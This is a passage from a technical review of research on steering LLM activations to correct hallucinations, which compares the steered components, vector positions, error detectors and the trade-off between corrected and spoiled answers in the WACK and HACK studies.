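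This is one of the more convincing results, partly because there is a clear reason to expect it. A post-answer vector can contain information about the words of the answer, such as whether they match the passage, which is of little use before the model has chosen them. But the comparison covers only the open-book data, because in the closed-book setting the model could give any wrong answer, so there is no fixed hallucination to append. The earlier methods mostly dealt with closed-book questions, so the result doesn't directly show that they would have done better with pre-answer vectors.

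### Averages or the classifier's direction

Simhi and colleagues found no clear pattern when they replaced the mass-mean direction with the classifier's, scaled to the same length, but there is some pattern when the two datasets are considered separately. On open-book questions, the classifier's direction gave better generation accuracy for three of the four components and lower perplexity for all four. It raised the accuracy of dynamic residual steering from 13.92% to 25.42%, the highest open-book figure for Llama 2 in any of the paper's tables. Perplexity was still 20.94, about two and a half times the normal level, so steering the heads seems the better choice, with an accuracy of 22.92% and a perplexity of 9.13.

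Steering with the classifier's direction had little effect on closed-book questions. When it replaced the mass-mean direction, the result fell from 55.58% to 50.17% for attention steering and from 62.17% to 53% for residual steering. Li and colleagues also found the mass-mean direction better on questions without a supporting text. These results weaken the case for generally preferring attention steering, since the best component to steer depends on the direction as well as the dataset.

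### Steering a fine-tuned model

Simhi and colleagues repeated the dynamic experiments on Goat-7B. The table gives the gain in generation accuracy over no steering, in percentage points.

| Component | Llama 2, open-book | Goat, open-book | Llama 2, closed-book | Goat, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 12.0 | 15.33 | 6.17 | 9.33 |
| Heads | 12.33 | 15.25 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| MLP | 1.83 | 9.67 | 0.0 | 6.17 |
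| Residual | 5.67 | 9.67 | 12.75 | 23.58 |

Goat gained more than Llama 2 in all eight comparisons, although the two models had about the same open-book classification accuracy for attention and heads. Simhi and colleagues' claim that perplexity did not suffer is only partly true. Open-book attention steering raised it by 5.41 for Goat and 2.65 for Llama 2. For the MLP and the residual stream, Goat's perplexity rose less.

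Fine-tuning may not be the cause of the larger gains. Each model has its own dataset, so Goat's hallucinations are on different questions and may be easier to correct. Goat's detectors are also slightly more accurate, which would let dynamic steering act in more places. The experiment included only one fine-tuned model, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Why attention might be a good place to steer

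*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation for the attention results. In this account, a model recalls a fact in two steps, and an error can come from either one. MLPs in the lower layers first retrieve many facts about the subject, and attention heads in the upper layers then select the one that answers the question.

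To tell failed retrieval from failed selection, they took fill-in questions such as "The capital city of France is" and converted each MLP output directly into scores over the model's vocabulary. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% at some layer, they counted the retrieval as successful and attributed the error to selection. By this test, selection accounted for 77.9% of errors in a Llama 2 model, 69.8% in Pythia (another open model), and only 32.7% in the older GPT-J.

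Yu and colleagues then added random noise to the subject's name, kept the runs in which the model came to favour the right answer, and swapped individual activations between the noisy and the original runs. Attention outputs in the upper layers mattered most for the selection errors, and MLP outputs in the lower layers for the retrieval errors. Noise failed to correct selection errors 45% of the time, compared with 86% for retrieval errors.

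The WACK datasets contain only questions the model can answer, so when it hallucinates on them, it should mostly be failing to select the right answer, not failing to retrieve it. If so, steering the attention block would act near the step that fails, while steering the MLPs would strengthen retrieval, which already works. This fits the weak MLP results for Llama 2, but it's still a hypothesis. Yu and colleagues didn't use steering vectors, and their questions weren't preceded by misleading examples or altered passages. Their test of retrieval is also lenient, since an answer only has to rank in the top 1% of the vocabulary, which is 320 tokens for Llama 2.

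Another possible explanation is simpler. A bad-shot or a passage can only influence the answer through the attention blocks, so steering there could weaken or strengthen that influence without affecting how the model selects facts from memory. Neither explanation accounts for why steering the residual stream gave better closed-book results.

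## How later studies tested and used the approach

Simhi and colleagues based their 2024 paper on the premise that steering can't recover an answer the weights don't contain, but they didn't test this until later, first with a prompt and then with steering vectors.

### Correcting errors with a prompt

In the October 2024 follow-up, Simhi and colleagues took 500 errors on questions whose answers the model knew (HK+) and 500 on questions whose answers it didn't know (HK-) for each model, dataset and kind of prompt. Before each prompt, they added a sentence telling the model to be factual and precise even if the text had problems. This corrected 9% to 51% of the HK+ errors, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the HK- errors.

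The top of that range depends on the wording. The original sentence corrected about half of Mistral's errors after bad-shots, but a close paraphrase corrected only 16% to 18% of them. Across all conditions, the paraphrase corrected 8% to 26% of HK+ cases and 0.6% to 3.4% of HK- cases. Both wordings therefore corrected a larger share of HK+ cases than HK- cases, but the size of the gap varied.

It's also doubtful that asking for facts is what corrected the errors. The "truthful" prompts already include a request for accuracy, yet a second such request corrected 17% to 34% of the errors made under them. Since HK+ answers change with the prompt, almost any new prompt should correct some errors. The overlap between HK+ sets from different prompts suggests that a new kind of prompt removes about 36% to 55% of the errors, if the sets are equal in size. The added sentence corrected more than 36%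 in only two of 24 conditions. A fair test would compare it with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

### Correcting errors with steering

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues used steering to check the knowledge labels. They reasoned that if the labels are right, steering should correct many HK+ cases and few HK- cases. They computed mass-mean vectors, added them to 48 attention heads at α = 5, and averaged the results over three random splits of the data. The table gives the range over four kinds of prompt, in percent. The last column shows the share of right answers that became wrong under the HK+ vector.

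| Questions | Model | HK+ corrected | HK- corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Gemma | 18.1–21.2 | 4.7–6.6 | 1.0–2.9 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 13.4–16.8 | 4.7–7.5 | 1.7–4.5 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 13.6–18.5 | 6.2–7.4 | 1.5–2.6 |
| Natural Questions | Gemma | 7.3–13.4 | 3.9–6.9 | 2.5–5.6 |
| Natural Questions | Llama | 11.2–19.0 | 2.2–5.4 | 3.9–6.7 |
| Natural Questions | Mistral | 12.9–23.2 | 4.0–6.0 | 1.5–4.1 |

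The prediction held in all 24 comparisons. The gap was smallest for Gemma on Natural Questions with the story of Alice and Bob, where the rates were 7.3% and 4.9%, a difference of about three answers in a test set of 142.

This is reasonable evidence that the labels separate two groups of questions, but weaker evidence that the groups differ in what the model knows. In an HK+ case, the right answer probably ranks just below the wrong one, so any small disturbance might be enough to reverse them. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, recommends controlling for this by steering with random vectors of the same size, but *HACK* reports no such control.

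The two groups also received different vectors. Simhi and colleagues computed the HK- vector from HK- errors and right answers, so it may mostly point from unfamiliar questions towards familiar ones. They had raised this concern about mixed data in their 2024 paper. Such a vector could fail even on questions whose answers the model knows. Applying the HK+ vector to the HK- questions would separate the vector's effect from that of the questions.

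About four fifths or more of the HK+ cases stayed wrong in nearly every condition, so failing to steer a model to an answer is weak evidence that it doesn't know the answer. The method can support the labels for a whole group of questions but can't check the label of a single one. The follow-up attributes the few HK- cases that changed in its own tests to mislabelling. That is plausible given the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found, though some of the answers may have changed by luck.

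### When steering does more harm than good

Simhi and colleagues call the effect on right answers minimal, since steering spoils no more than 7% of them. But right answers greatly outnumber HK+ errors. If h is the share of known questions that are HK+, r the share of those that steering corrects, and s the share of right answers it spoils, accuracy on known questions changes by

hr − (1 − h)s

For Llama on Natural Questions with the realistic prompts, h is 10.6%, r is 19.0% and s is 6.7%. Steering every question would gain 2 percentage points of accuracy and lose 6, a net loss of 4. The same calculation gives a net loss in 23 of the 24 conditions, although two or three of the losses are too small to be meaningful. The exception is Mistral on Natural Questions with the truthful prompts, where accuracy would rise by about 0.9 points.

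This doesn't show in the test data because they contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as the 2024 test data did. When a model gets only one in ten of the questions it knows wrong, an intervention has to correct wrong answers at nine times the rate it spoils right ones to break even. Huang similarly notes that interventions with equal net gains can have very different rates of repair and harm, and proposes reporting both.

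*HACK* was designed to test labels, so the net loss from steering doesn't mean the study failed. That loss is the strongest argument so far for the 2024 paper's dynamic steering. But the argument is based only on arithmetic, because Simhi and colleagues steered every input in *HACK* and didn't try using a detector to choose which inputs to steer.

### What became of the 2024 recipe

The 2024 advice was to steer the whole attention block, only where a detector predicts an error, with a vector computed before the answer. *HACK* instead steered single heads with vectors from the last token of the answer, as in the older methods, and did not limit steering to cases where a detector predicted an error.

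Simhi and colleagues chose the heads after a small trial with Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, using one random seed and about 84 validation questions per group. At α = 5 the results were:

| Component | HK+ corrected (%) | Right answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 32.1 | 84.5 |
| Attention | 15.5 | 92.9 |
| Heads | 13.1 | 97.6 |
| Residual | 0.0 | 0.0 |

They picked the option that did the least damage. Attention steering and head steering differed by two corrected errors and four spoiled answers, hardly enough to overturn the earlier recommendation. Static residual steering collapsed, as it had in 2024. The trial didn't test any dynamic steering, including the dynamic residual steering that had worked best on closed-book questions.

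The MLP result is more surprising because steering the MLP did not help Llama 2 on closed-book questions in 2024. Here it corrected twice as many errors as any other component at the same α. This counts against the idea that MLP steering must fail on known answers because the MLPs have already retrieved them. But the models, vectors and prompts all differ between the two experiments. The same α may also steer the MLP more strongly, which would explain part of its lead, since raising α to 10 for the heads corrected 28.6% of errors while keeping 89.6% of right answers.

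*HACK* could also have extended the comparison of pre-answer and post-answer vectors to closed-book questions. By 2025 Simhi and colleagues had thousands of wrong closed-book answers from the models themselves, but they computed only post-answer vectors. They had called for tests on more models and settings in the 2024 paper's limitations section. The later work added models and prompts but did little to extend the comparison of steering choices.

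### Detecting an error before the model makes it

Dynamic steering needs a hallucination detector that works before the model answers. The follow-up study tested whether such a detector needs data built for that specific model.

For comparison, Simhi and colleagues made a standard generic dataset. They paired each question once with its right answer and once with a plausible wrong answer written by Mistral, then trained linear classifiers on the activations at the end of the answer. They put bad-shots before the questions in both datasets to make them more comparable. The classifiers trained on generic data were always worse at distinguishing a model's own HK+ errors from its right answers, even when the model was Mistral.

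In the second test, the classifiers predicted the error from the last token of the question. According to the follow-up, those trained on model-specific activations from that position did well for all three models, while the generic ones performed at chance or below. A generic dataset can't be used to train a detector at this position, because each question appears with both labels and the activations are identical until the answer starts. In a model-specific dataset, each question has one label, which depends on what the model goes on to do.

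That argument is sound, but the gap exaggerates the value of model-specific data, because much of the generic classifiers' failure comes from a change in position. They were trained at the end of the answer and tested at the end of the question. Model-specific classifiers trained at the end of the answer also did worse after this change. On Mistral, they reached 60% to 70% at some layers for TriviaQA and stayed low for Natural Questions.

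All these early-detection results use prompts with bad-shots, so the detectors may partly be picking out questions on which three wrong examples sway the model. When Simhi and colleagues trained classifiers on bad-shot prompts and tested them on the Alice-and-Bob ones, accuracy at the 15th layer fell by only about 5 points on average. That is encouraging, but those classifiers read the activations after the answer, so the result may not carry over to early detection.

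A practical system would also have to tell HK+ from HK-, so that it could steer for HK+ and look up the answer for HK-. A system using the classifiers tested would often choose the wrong remedy. They sorted answers into HK+, HK- and correct with 60% to 70% accuracy with bad-shots and about 50% with the other prompts, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Confident errors

Many other methods have a model decline to answer when it is uncertain. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) examined how often a model shows no uncertainty when it answers incorrectly despite knowing the correct answer.

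They found HK+ errors with two prompts, the story of Alice and Bob and a child's request for help with a school project. They then measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers have the same meaning. For each measure they chose the threshold t that minimises

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

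using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the HK+ errors were above the threshold. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, in their base versions and in versions trained to follow instructions. Confidence was no lower in the larger Gemma-2-27B.

"Certain" overstates the model's confidence in some of these cases. Mistral's threshold for first-token probability was about 0.5 with the child's prompt, so an answer could count as certain when its first token was only slightly more likely than not. The instruction-trained version is a better example of confident error, since about a fifth of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

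Some confident "errors" could also be grading mistakes, for instance when a model gives a synonym of the expected answer. Simhi and colleagues used deliberately harsh filters that removed 10% to 45% of the apparent hallucinations, so grading mistakes are a less likely explanation for the rest.

Many of the confident errors recur from one prompt to the other. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the Jaccard similarity between the sets of confident errors under the two prompts was 0.28, compared with 0.05 for random sets of errors of the same size. Simhi and colleagues take this as evidence of a distinct kind of error. A simpler reading is that a model's confidence depends largely on the question, so a wrong answer it strongly favours under one prompt is likely to recur under another. *HACK* later found similar rates, 9% to 43%, with a wider range of mostly neutral prompts.

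Methods that withhold uncertain answers let many confident errors through, which is close to true by definition because these errors were selected for high certainty. *HACK* also tested linear classifiers on the same cases. They caught confident errors almost as well as other errors, whereas uncertainty measures and prompts asking the model to check itself did much worse. Training a classifier on data in which 65% of the examples were confident errors helped a little more. This supports using a detector that reads activations, as dynamic steering does, although these classifiers only made the model decline to answer and didn't trigger steering.

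### Use by other researchers

There is little sign that researchers outside the group have followed the 2024 paper's advice. Among the group's own later papers, neither *HACK* nor the revised follow-up cites it, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* credits the follow-up with the method for finding errors that models make despite knowing the answer.

One outside paper that cites it, *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses its term "openbook hallucination" for errors that models make despite having accurate source text, whereas the 2024 passages were deliberately false. The method nonetheless resembles dynamic attention steering. The model writes a short stretch of text, and a linear classifier scores it by how much each attention head attended to the source rather than to the model's own words. If the score is poor, the method changes those attention weights and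 the model rewrites the stretch.

With Llama-2-7B, this reduced the number of hallucinated summaries of 1,000 news articles from 510 to 410. An earlier trial changed the weights in every head without using a classifier. This helped slightly at low strength but ruined the summaries at high strength, where a score for overlap with reference summaries fell from 0.24 to 0.08. Wang and colleagues conclude that a method should intervene only where it detects a problem. The trial is consistent with that conclusion, but it varied only the strength of the changes, so it can't show how much the classifier contributes. Wang and colleagues detect errors after the text has been generated, and they don't credit the 2024 paper with the idea of intervening selectively.

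Other recent work suggests that the 2024 method's "dynamic" steering may be too simple, because it only switches a fixed vector on or off at a fixed strength. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, chose among several vectors according to the meaning of the question. This worked better than a single fixed vector, which on one task made the model perform worse than it did without steering. *TRACESTEER* (2026), which studies language models that refine a whole text over several steps, reports that steering can make answers less reliable if its strength doesn't adapt, even when its direction does.

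Huang's review covers 116 works, 48 of them on changing a model's internal states, and includes nothing by Simhi. The selection isn't exhaustive, so the omission proves little by itself. Huang describes work by Lou and colleagues, who, like Simhi and colleagues, compute a direction at the end of the prompt. They use it to influence which of two conflicting sources a model follows. Huang also proposes a comparison that varies the token position of the intervention while keeping the data, layers and strength fixed. No published study appears to have run such a comparison on the WACK datasets.
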